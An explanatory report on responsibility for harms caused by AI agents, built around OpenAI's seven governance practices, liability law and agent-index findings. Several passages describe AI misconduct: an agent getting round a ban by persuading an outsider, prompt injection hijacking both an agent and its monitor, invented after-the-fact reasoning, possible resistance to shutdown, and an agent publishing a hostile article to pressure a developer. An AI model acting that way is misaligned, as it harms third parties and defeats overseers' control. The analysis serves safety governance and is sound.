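# Indirect Effects of AI Agents on Society, and Who Should Be Responsible for Which Safety Practice

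## AI agents, the parties behind them, and two kinds of harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, with limited direct supervision. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, but an agent can also book one by searching for it, comparing prices, filling in the passenger's details and paying. Most current agents combine a large language model, which plans the steps, with ordinary software tools that the model can use to search the web, change a database, send an email or run code. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine office work, and individuals use them as personal assistants.

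An agent's mistakes can cost money or do damage before anyone has looked at them. Often several parties could have prevented the damage, including the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent around it and the person who gave the agent its goal. Lawyers, regulators and AI companies are arguing over which party should take which precaution. A separate worry is that when many people and firms use agents at once, some harms could occur even if every agent did what its user wanted.

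### What makes a system an agent

A group of lawyers, academics and officials acknowledged in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), that "AI agent" has no agreed definition. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper published by OpenAI in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with no cutoff, and split it into four components.

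Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person to achieve, and how wide a range of goals the system can handle. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than a classifier that only labels text as one or the other. Environmental complexity is how complex a setting the system can succeed in, including how many fields, people and outside tools are involved and how long the work takes. A program that plays every board game expertly ranks higher than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with circumstances nobody planned for. Rule-based customer-service software is less adaptable than a human employee. Independent execution is the extent to which the system can reliably reach its goal without a person stepping in. A car that drives itself under certain conditions is more independent than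 one that always needs a driver.

A system can rank high on one component of agenticness and low on another. For example, a chess program may need no supervision but operate in a very simple world. A high degree of agenticness also doesn't imply consciousness, a humanlike manner or a body.

An agent's freedom to choose how it reaches a goal probably matters most for questions of responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has. When the agent reaches the user's goal by a route that harms somebody, no person chose that route, so the usual method of tracing an act back to someone's decision works badly.

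### The parties

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the main roles with a scheduling assistant. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained GPT-4, the model inside the assistant. Another company is the system provider. It turns the model into a product by designing the interface, writing the model's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and supplying a template for invitation emails. OpenAI shares this role because it runs the model and connects it to tools such as a space for executing code. The user is the customer who opens a session and types in some scheduling requirements.

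The other roles appear when an organisation uses the assistant. Suppose a dental clinic buys it and a receptionist uses it to arrange appointments. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use for its own purposes, and the receptionist is the user. The firm whose calendar software the assistant reads and edits is a tool provider. Whoever operates the chips and data centre is the compute provider. Patients who receive the appointment invitations are third parties, because they neither built the agent nor chose to use it. A data protection authority, which can enforce rules on how the clinic handles patients' details, is a regulator. A standards body publishes technical specifications, such as a common format the assistant could use to identify itself to another clinic's software. Firms follow these specifications voluntarily unless a law or contract obliges them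 to.

A company can hold several roles or share a role with other companies. If the company that built the assistant also trains the model further on its own data, it becomes a joint model developer. IMDA expands the list to nine actors in an annex, with separate entries for platforms on which others build agents and for firms that supply or run the software that coordinates an agent's steps.

The vocabulary is a nuisance, mainly because of the word "deployer".

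| Party | Shavit and colleagues | IMDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model developer | Model developer | Provider |
| System provider | System deployer | System provider | Provider |
| Deployer | No separate term | Deployer | Deployer |
| User at work | User | End user | Deployer (normally the employer) |
| Private user | User | End user | Neither |

A duty that falls on "the deployer" would therefore bind the software company under OpenAI's definition, but the clinic under Singapore's or the EU's. Like OpenAI, Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for the business that adapts a model to a specific use, and they call the EU's terminology unhelpful. Singapore's group lists tool providers as a separate category, while OpenAI's paper counts them among the third parties that an agent deals with.

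A party's role does not by itself determine how much responsibility it has. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes medical diagnoses. More of the responsibility may fall on the doctor when the agent is used in a hospital, and more on the company when it sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic app.

### Direct harm and indirect effects

A direct harm is one that somebody can trace to a particular agent's actions. In a hypothetical case from Shavit and colleagues, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

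Indirect effects come from the use of many agents and from how people react to it. The distinction draws on *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which argued that analysts had concentrated on accidents and misuse and so looked only at the last step before a harm. Technology can also do damage by changing the situation in which everyone acts. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, though historians dispute how much this mattered. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. Their argument suggests a useful test, which is whether the risk would fall much if one actor behaved differently. It would in the plane ticket example, but often would not with an indirect effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche,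 where the steepness of the slope matters more than whatever set off the slide.

OpenAI's paper names four indirect effects. In an adoption race, firms or governments use agents before checking them properly because they fear falling behind rivals that already use them. Labour displacement occurs when agents take over tasks and some workers lose their jobs or bargaining power, while people and firms differ in how well they can use agents. The balance between attack and defence shifts when agents automate one side's work more readily than the other's, for example in cybersecurity. Correlated failures happen when many agents fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a model, training data or infrastructure.

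The boundary between the two kinds of harm is blurry. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The death looks like a direct harm because investigators could trace it to one vehicle, but competition also helped to cause it. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car compare badly with competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

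Because of this overlap, a rule about direct harm can also slow an adoption race. If Uber expects to pay for such a death, it has a reason to leave the brake on. Liability helps much less when nobody can be identified as causing the harm. A translator whose rates fall because thousands of clients now use agents has nobody to sue. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but expect indirect effects to need measures across whole industries or societies as well.

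### Who should have prevented it?

Claims for compensation rely mostly on two legal rules, negligence and strict liability. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable party in the same position would take, where the law imposes a duty of care towards the person harmed. The victim has to prove that failure and show that it caused a loss of a foreseeable type. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm that its product or activity causes, however careful it was. The victim must still prove the harm and its cause and, in product cases, a defect.

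Economists use the Hand rule, named after the American judge Learned Hand and dating from a 1947 case, to decide how much care is reasonable. A party is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (1998) says that accidents that are "relatively inexpensive to prevent" ought not to happen, and that those who could have prevented them should be liable. To apply the rule to the plane ticket with invented numbers, if one shopping session in 1,000 ends in a mistaken purchase of $2,000, the expected loss is $2 a session. A confirmation screen that costs 10 cents a session is worth having, and a system provider who leaves it out is negligent. A user whose time is worth $18 an hour would spend $3 watching the agent for ten minutes to avoid a $2 loss, so not watching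 is reasonable.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this way of thinking a more general form in 1970. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, singles out two of Calabresi's ideas as lastingly useful: that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them, and that responsibility should therefore go to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi thought negligence law was an absurd way to reach that goal, but Landes and Posner (1987), in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*, argued that the existing rules on the whole encourage an efficient level of safety. Posner later objected that Calabresi had neither studied how negligence law works in practice nor proposed a replacement, and pointed to research in which liability for negligence reduced accidents. OpenAI's paper cites Landes and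 Posner for its aim of reducing harm from agents as efficiently as possible.

When an AI agent causes harm, it can be hard to tell which party could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In the plane ticket example, the model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the system provider could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the credit card, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer's consent. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows the other's costs, both may take too little care. Care by one party reduces the expected liability of both by making an accident less likely, but the careful party pays for all of it, so each relies on the other. A fine for breaking a rule of conduct avoids this problem because it applies whether or not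 an accident happens, though the paper's comparison of fines with liability assumes an ideal regulator that no industry has captured.

Their model only partly fits AI agents. A model developer and a system provider can divide duties by contract, but a user can't do so with an airline that has never heard of the agent. The model also assumes that if one party takes care, the other doesn't need to, but a confirmation screen doesn't help if the user clicks through it. Still, the model gives a reason to settle duties in advance, which is the purpose of the seven safety practices in OpenAI's paper.

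### Many hands and the nearest human

Even after harm has occurred, it may be impossible to say whose failure mattered. Writers on technology call this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's analysis to machine learning, explains how the problem begins inside a single company. No one is responsible for every development decision, separate groups of engineers build separate modules, and the people who formulate a problem may hand it to others who choose the type of model and the training procedure. The difficulty grows when several companies are involved, because each tends to take responsibility only for the component it directly controls, a pattern that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes.

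Knowledge is scattered in the same way. The model developer knows the model's typical failures but not what people will use it for, while users know their own purposes but may never have heard of those failures. The businesses in between, which adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only when components interact, so nobody in the chain could have seen them earlier. They conclude that placing the whole burden on one party would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. IMDA's paper includes a table of what each party controls and distinguishes two difficulties in assigning responsibility. Sometimes the facts are clear but the division of blame is still debatable. At other times, a claimant cannot afford to establish the facts, or trade secrets block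 access to them.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a person who has limited control over an automated system but absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

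One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take control. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped, then sounded again whenever a pilot made the correct move. American headlines focused on the pilots' confusion. Further down, one typical report mentioned that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that plane. Blame followed a similar pattern after the Uber crash. Soon after the death, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges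 against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Elish does not say that these people made no mistakes, or that every automated system produces a scapegoat. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because the publicity came after months of investigation. A handful of famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. Still, a receptionist who approves forty of an agent's actions in a morning could plausibly end up in the pilots' position.

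In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, its user and the system itself, and 36% of them gave the system a share. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. Some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the system. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the percentage depends on how one calculates the shift, and because the participants were online volunteers who did not deliberate together as a jury would.

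Even a small shift of blame to the victim can be expensive for them. If an injury is worth $100,000 and a jury finds the victim 1% at fault, the victim can still recover $99,000 where courts deduct the victim's share. Under the older American rule of contributory negligence, which bars any claimant who was even slightly at fault, the victim gets nothing.

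## OpenAI's 2023 proposal: seven safety practices and who could carry out each

OpenAI published its white paper on agents in December 2023, when most agents were still experimental. Shavit and colleagues open with the example of the plane ticket to Japan and ask which precautions could have prevented the purchase and who was best placed to take them. They don't single out one party as responsible, because the developer, the provider, the user and the airline can each blame the other three. In the worst case, the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the purchase.

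In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) retold the story with a California roll and a non-refundable $2,000 ticket. The worry was that when everybody could have acted, nobody feels obliged to. Shavit contrasted this with a dispute then in the news, in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, but lost the case. That case was easy because the passenger had dealt with only one company.

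For harder cases, Shavit and colleagues want society to agree in advance on what a prudent developer, provider and user should each do. They offer seven practices as a starting point. They leave out protection against attackers who hijack an agent, although they expect hijacking to be a serious problem. They also leave out methods of training a model to be capable and to follow its user's goals, because these methods were changing too fast to call any of them best practice.

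The table combines the paper with Shavit's talk, which was more willing to match practices to parties.

| Practice | Model developer | System provider | User | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing suitability | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Tests each subtask and the whole agent | Tries cases with known answers | |
| Limits and approval | Trains some limits into the model | Blocks actions, builds approval screens | Sets limits, reviews requests | |
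| Default behaviour | Trains cautious defaults | Adds defaults to the system prompt | Overrides them when needed | |
| Legible activity | Makes reasoning easier to read | Shows actions and reasoning | Reads them | |
| Automatic monitoring | | Runs a monitor | Can run a separate one | |
| Attributability | | Links the agent to its user | Answers for the agent | Third parties ask for identification |
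| Interruptibility | Trains the model to accept shutdown | Builds the stop control and a fallback | Stops the agent | Compute provider can cut it off |

### Testing suitability

Before anyone relies on an agent, the system provider or the user should check that it does the intended job reliably in the conditions where it will be used. A provider can start by testing each subtask separately. One early company that used GPT-4 to build an agent for troubleshooting Amazon's cloud service wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. If there are too many subtasks to list, Shavit and colleagues suggest testing the risky ones first, such as financial transactions.

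An agent can do well on every part and still fail often at the whole job, because errors compound. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. For a task of 50 steps:

- at 99% reliability per step, 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61
- at 99.9% reliability per step, 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails at about two in five 50-step tasks. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to one half. If p is the chance of getting each step right, that length is ln 0.5 / ln p, which gives about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that barely shows on a short test can therefore make much longer tasks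 feasible.

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. Their accuracy changes as a task goes on, and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model", not a confirmed law. Runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

Better engineering can also make long tasks more likely to succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how to break a task into the smallest possible steps and correct errors along the way. Suppose three agents attempt every step and the majority answer is used. If each is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and a 50-step task succeeds in about 98.5% of cases. Voting this way triples the computation, and it only works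 for tasks that divide into steps whose answers a program can compare.

Stricter reliability targets require more testing. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the runs have to resemble real use. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to the real ones. They expected rare, unforeseen events to delay agents, as such events had delayed self-driving cars.

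The paper leaves open how much testing is enough and how to divide the work. It would be wasteful for every provider to repeat a check that the model developer could do once, such as whether the model tends to follow its user's goals. But the developer can't test for uses it doesn't know about. Another open question is when a user who puts an agent to an unintended use becomes responsible for the consequences.

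### Limits and approval

Some actions are too consequential to delegate even to an agent that is nearly always right. The system provider can make the agent ask for approval before a large, irreversible payment, block other actions, or pause the agent until a person reviews its work. In the plane ticket example, an approval screen would have taken the user a few seconds.

Approval only helps if people understand what they are approving. When an agent asks too often, people start approving requests without reading them, and may end up in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where they are blamed for failures they had little control over. Tighter limits on what the agent can do reduce the number of requests but also make the agent less useful.

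An agent may also find a way around a ban. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is barred from taking a certain action but allowed to send emails, and that persuades someone outside to take the action instead. The provider can reduce this risk by routing all the agent's contact with the outside world through monitored channels. Limits that exist only as written instructions can also fail on long tasks. According to *The Horizon Gap*, an agent that compresses its record of earlier work may drop a safety instruction because nothing since the start has made it look relevant. A block in the surrounding software avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

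The paper leaves open who should choose the actions that need approval, and whether some, such as forming a contract, should always need it. It also raises the idea of a minimum review time for costly decisions. Whether this becomes agreed practice would affect who is at fault when a user approves an action too quickly. If it does, a provider that leaves out the minimum review time has failed to follow the practice, but otherwise the user seems careless.

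### Default behaviour

Users don't want to list all their preferences before getting help with a cake. Model developers can instead train a model to assume, for example, that people don't want it to spend their money unasked, and to prefer the least disruptive way of reaching a goal. System providers can put similar defaults in the system prompt and have the agent ask when the user's goal is unclear. Any of these measures might have stopped the agent in the example from going to the airline's website.

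The main drawback is that frequent questions make an agent tiresome to use. The answers may also contain private information. Having more information about the user doesn't guarantee better behaviour, since some AI systems have used such information to tell people what they already seem to believe.

Responsibility for an agent's default behaviors is hard to assign because the model developer may never have intended its model for that agent. A company that trains a model to draft marketing copy has no obvious reason to teach it caution with credit cards. A provider that later connects the model to a payment system needs that caution but may be unable to retrain the model. Shavit and colleagues ask how the developer and provider should divide the duty but don't answer. They also warn against making the list of expected defaults too long, since regulators or insurers might one day hold developers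 to it.

### Legible activity

A user who can see what an agent is doing may catch a mistake before it matters. The system provider can show the user a log of the agent's actions, the information returned by outside tools, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out in words. A search for flights would have stood out in a log of shopping for flour and cream cheese. A log also slows the agent less than requiring approval does, so it can cover many more actions. But the user may see an action only after it has happened, so Shavit and colleagues want actions taken without prior approval to be easier to reverse.

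Written reasoning is weaker evidence than a record of actions. Models sometimes reach an answer differently from how they describe, and an agent that has to justify an action afterwards is likely to invent an explanation. The reasoning can also run to thousands of words per action. A summary is easier to read, but the reader has to trust that it is accurate. Requiring readable reasoning may also reduce performance if future models work better with compressed reasoning that people can't follow.

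The paper raises the question of whether providers should have to reveal an agent's whole "internal monologue". How much of it a user should have to read matters equally for assigning blame. A provider that supplies a 40-page log has technically made the agent legible, but it would be harsh to call the user careless for missing a line on page 31.

### Automatic monitoring

A second AI system can check the agent's reasoning and actions, which people don't have time to read, against the user's goals and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. The system provider is usually best placed to run this monitor because the provider already has the records, but a user could run one too. Shavit thought this was perhaps the most promising of the seven practices, and liked a suggestion from the audience that users be able to have a rival company's model check the work.

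A rival's model is attractive as a monitor because it may not share the agent's weaknesses. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of tasks and the monitor misses one mistake in ten. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's mistakes, only 0.1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. But an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). If the monitor reads the same page and runs on a similar model, the instructions may take over both, leaving the attack unreported.

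Using the same model to check everything the agent writes can double the cost of running it, or more than double it if the monitor also reasons at length. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss more. Providers that compete on price have a reason to skimp on monitoring, and the expense is hardest on small firms. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because somebody has to process, and perhaps store, a record of what people ask their agents to do. Users may censor themselves, and an authoritarian government could use the system to control people. Choosing who runs the monitor therefore partly determines who sees these records, and the paper leaves that choice open.

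### Attributability

Attributability is meant to deter people who won't turn on an approval screen, such as fraudsters, by making it likely that a victim or the authorities can trace an agent's actions to whoever is behind it. The system provider could give each agent an identifier, similar to a business registration, that points to its user. A bank or shop could then require the identifier before it shares private data or accepts a payment. The airline could also have used such an identifier to find out whose agent was buying a ticket and ask that person to confirm.

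In a February 2026 case described in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI 'agents'* (2026), the software developer Scott Shambaugh reported that an agent had published a hostile article about him to make him accept its changes to an open-source project. Somebody later claimed to own the agent and to have given it only general instructions, but remained anonymous, so Shambaugh had nobody to hold to account.

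Identification doesn't help people who never get the chance to ask for it, such as the victims of a hacker who used an agent to prepare an attack. Criminals will also try to forge identifiers, as they do to get past banks' identity checks, and a universal requirement would make it easier to monitor what everyone does with AI. Shavit and colleagues therefore prefer to keep identification optional and let third parties insist on it when the stakes are high. They suggest adapting the certificates that web browsers use to verify websites, but don't say who should run or pay for the system. Several companies have since introduced their own identifiers.

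### Interruptibility

The crudest safeguard is an off switch. The system provider builds it and the user decides when to use it, either to stop the agent altogether or to take away one power, such as access to a bank account. Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has invited two when the user stops it, those two may turn up to a meeting that nobody is organising. The paper's remedy is to prepare a fallback before the work starts, in this case an automatic message to anyone already invited. If the agent has started other agents, the switch has to stop them as well.

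If the user can't or won't stop an agent that is doing harm, the system provider or the data centre could step in. Shavit and colleagues suggest that either might bear some of the responsibility for serious harm that it could have stopped. To step in, a data centre would need a rough idea of what its customers' agents are doing, which again raises a privacy problem. Model developers also have a role, because a model that is trying to finish its task should not resist being switched off.

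An off switch cannot help once an agent has done something irreversible, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. Shavit said that some actions cannot be undone and that agents should generally not take them. An organisation can also come to depend on an agent so heavily that stopping it would be too disruptive. Falling back on human staff may not be enough, as in the paper's example of a lender whose loan chatbots all fail at once.

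The paper leaves several questions open, including whether users should approve an action only if it comes with a fallback, and who should be responsible for an agent that nobody can stop. It suggests settling in advance how far developers, providers and users will be accountable for such an agent, so that they have a reason to invest in better controls.

### Finding out who fell short

If society agreed on a version of these practices as a baseline, an investigator could compare what each party did with what the baseline required after an accident, and look for the lapse that allowed the harm. Regulators could write the baseline into rules, and insurers could include it in policies. Courts could use it to decide what a reasonable provider or user would have done.

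Shavit and colleagues used the roles only to organise the discussion and were careful not to assign duties. They also left open how companies that share a role should split its duties. They had no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability and hoped others would work on it. When the paper came out, OpenAI also offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents' effects and on making them safe.

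OpenAI had good reason not to settle the matter alone, because a baseline written by one party would be easy to distrust. Most of the work in the table falls to the system provider, and in 2023 OpenAI was selling its models to many companies in that role. It was also a provider itself, though, through ChatGPT, so the list doesn't simply pass the burden on to customers. Shavit said in the talk that companies could not answer these questions by themselves.

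The approach is harder to apply when everyone did their part. In the dental clinic example, suppose the model developer trained the model to ask when unsure, the provider tested the scheduling assistant on 3,000 bookings without a failure and ran a monitor, and the receptionist properly reviewed every request that needed approval. The assistant then confuses two patients with the same name and moves the wrong appointment. The change is too minor to need approval, and the monitor misses the error. A patient who has taken an unpaid day off arrives to find no dentist available and loses $200.

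Everyone in this example met the baseline, so no one can be held responsible for deviating from it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other aim, that somebody should answer for every uncompensated direct harm. Achieving both aims would require a further rule for deciding who pays when every party has met the baseline.

Such cases would probably be common, because any baseline that follows the Hand rule tolerates some accidents. Also, 3,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. A provider that handles a million bookings a year could make close to 1,000 mistakes without contradicting its test results.

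Negligence law would leave the loss with the patient. That might be acceptable for a user who had chosen the agent and saved time by using it, but the patient did neither. Strict liability would make the clinic or the provider compensate the patient. Insurance would also cover the patient's $200 loss. The paper mentions a proposal to give agents legal personality and require insurance for them, but doesn't endorse it. Society could also tighten the baseline after the accident, for example by requiring agents to check dates of birth. This would protect later patients, but it would be unfair to judge the first clinic by a rule that didn't exist at the time.

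The baseline is also incomplete when two parties both fell short and either could have prevented the harm. It identifies both as at fault but doesn't determine how much each should pay. It seems best treated as a test for fault, to be supplemented by one rule for dividing losses and another for accidents where no one was at fault.

### How far companies follow the practices

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. It excluded specialised agents, such as those that only do legal analysis. The researchers searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only four companies replied with substantive comments. The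 researchers did not test the agents, so a blank entry means they found no public information, and the company may be doing more than it publishes.

Little evidence of testing is public. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 were blank. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a published safety document about the agent itself and not just the underlying model. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only these four of them had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent.

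Testing the model alone can't replace testing the agent, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Staufer told Free Malaysia Today that evaluating an agent in the context where people use it is very hard, and that nobody outside the very big AI companies currently does it. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found ample information about what agents could do but little about safety.

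The other practices were more visible but inconsistent. Some coding agents asked for confirmation before they edited files or ran commands, and some browser agents asked before logins and payments. Users of five of the 30 agents could not easily intervene once a task had begun. Ten agents showed detailed records of their actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop control, and on some business platforms a customer could not stop one agent without stopping them all. Identification was rarer still, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically.

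The same practice can be easy for one company and hard for another. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent and runs it, so it can coordinate precautions at every stage. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, offers a platform called Breeze, where business customers set up their own agents using OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with these agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically, such as when a database changes, can run in the background without it. If one of those agents does damage, HubSpot and the customer can each blame the other, because the customer configured the agent and HubSpot allowed the configuration.

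Missing information is a problem for OpenAI's approach even if companies test more than they disclose. A clinic can't choose the better-tested assistant if neither provider publishes its results, and an injured patient can't easily find out which party skipped a test. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and governments may need to require disclosure.

A meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced a consensus report that divides duties in more detail. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of leading AI companies, government institutes and universities. Its part on agents sets out ten principles, most of which correspond to OpenAI's seven practices. The list adds resistance to attackers, which OpenAI had left out, and the stability of systems in which many agents interact.

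Unlike OpenAI's paper, the consensus report says which party should do what. For interruptibility, the company that builds the agent should put the stop control where the agent can't tamper with it, and the deployer should decide what level of risk justifies using it. Whoever controls the computing environment should reverse the agent's effects where necessary. The contributors cite warnings from Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. They favour requiring human approval only for the riskier actions and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

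The contributors also conclude that no single actor controls the full stack: the model, the software around it, the outside tools and the computers on which everything runs. Even OpenAI has limited control over the external tools that ChatGPT Agent uses. Developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects are each primarily responsible for different controls. Some duties lack a clear owner. In systems with several agents, for example, keeping the records consistent falls to "whoever operates the orchestration layer", and the companies involved may disagree about who that is.

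The Singapore guidance is not binding. It doesn't cover agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, and it leaves for further research the harms that spread through society to people not involved in an agent's use. Its contributors think methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility for them are still at an early stage.

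## Coding agents: competitive pressure, skipped checks and a deleted database

Coding agents write and change software from plain-language instructions. Checking their work takes time, and a firm that skips the checks can release new features sooner. OpenAI's 2023 white paper uses this situation to illustrate adoption races. In its example, a software company suspects that a competitor lets coding agents work without supervision, and fears losing customers if it keeps checking everything its own agents produce. The agents' code usually works but occasionally contains a serious security flaw, which people under pressure miss or ignore. If every firm reasons this way, all their software ends up open to attack, even though each firm would have preferred to go slower.

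### A two-firm game

A simple game shows how firms can reach a result that none of them wants. Suppose firms A and B each choose whether to check their agents' code before releasing it. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first. These could be profits in millions of dollars.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B checks, A earns 4 by skipping and 3 by checking. If B skips, A earns 2 by skipping and 1 by checking. Skipping is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms skip and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both checked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to check wouldn't help, because each firm would still gain by breaking it.

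Now suppose that skipping carries an expected penalty f, such as a fine. A's payoff from skipping falls to 4 − f if B checks and to 2 − f if B skips. Checking earns A 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it is the better choice in both cases if f > 1. Both firms then check, neither is penalized, and each earns 3 instead of the 2 it would earn without the penalty.

The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. If a regulator catches one in ten firms that skip checks, the fine has to exceed 10 to deter skipping, which a small firm may not be able to pay. Under strict liability, a firm has enough incentive to check only if checking lowers its expected damages by more than 1.

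### What the game leaves out

The table omits some reasons real firms have to check their code. If customers learn that a firm skips checks, some will leave, and enough lost business would cancel the gain from skipping. But customers rarely see how a supplier reviews its code, and a flaw can stay hidden for years.

Competitors also face this choice more than once. Suppose the two firms play every year, and each checks until the other skips, then skips forever after. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next year's profit. A firm that always checks earns a total of 3/(1 − δ), while a firm that starts skipping earns 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Always checking earns at least as much if δ is at least ½, a threshold most businesses would easily meet. But each firm has to know whether the other checked, and firms can't see each other's code reviews.

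The table may also understate how much skipping checks hurts the firm itself. A breach can mean days of downtime and expensive repairs. If the table's payoffs don't already include these losses, and the expected loss exceeds 1, the firm will check even without an outside penalty, provided its managers estimate the risk correctly. They may misjudge it if failures are rare enough.

The payoffs leave out losses to outsiders, such as customers whose data leaked. If each firm earned 3.5 instead of 2 when both skipped checks, the firms would no longer wish they could stop the race, and only outsiders would suffer. The penalty for skipping would also have to rise above 2.5 to make checking dominant, because a firm whose rival skips would earn 3.5 by skipping and 1 by checking.

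### What developers say about pressure

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers about the risks of the agents they build. The developers came from different product teams, and all had some experience dealing with such risks. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks they had earlier rated as relevant to their product and explained the ranking. They then diagrammed one risk their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the precautions against each.

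The developers mostly acted on risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen prioritised risks that the agent would do its job badly, 13 prioritised risks that could put users off, and 12 prioritised failures after release. Eleven mentioned the consequences of breaking regulations, which somewhat supports the idea that penalties change behaviour. Wider harms such as job losses were not among their central concerns.

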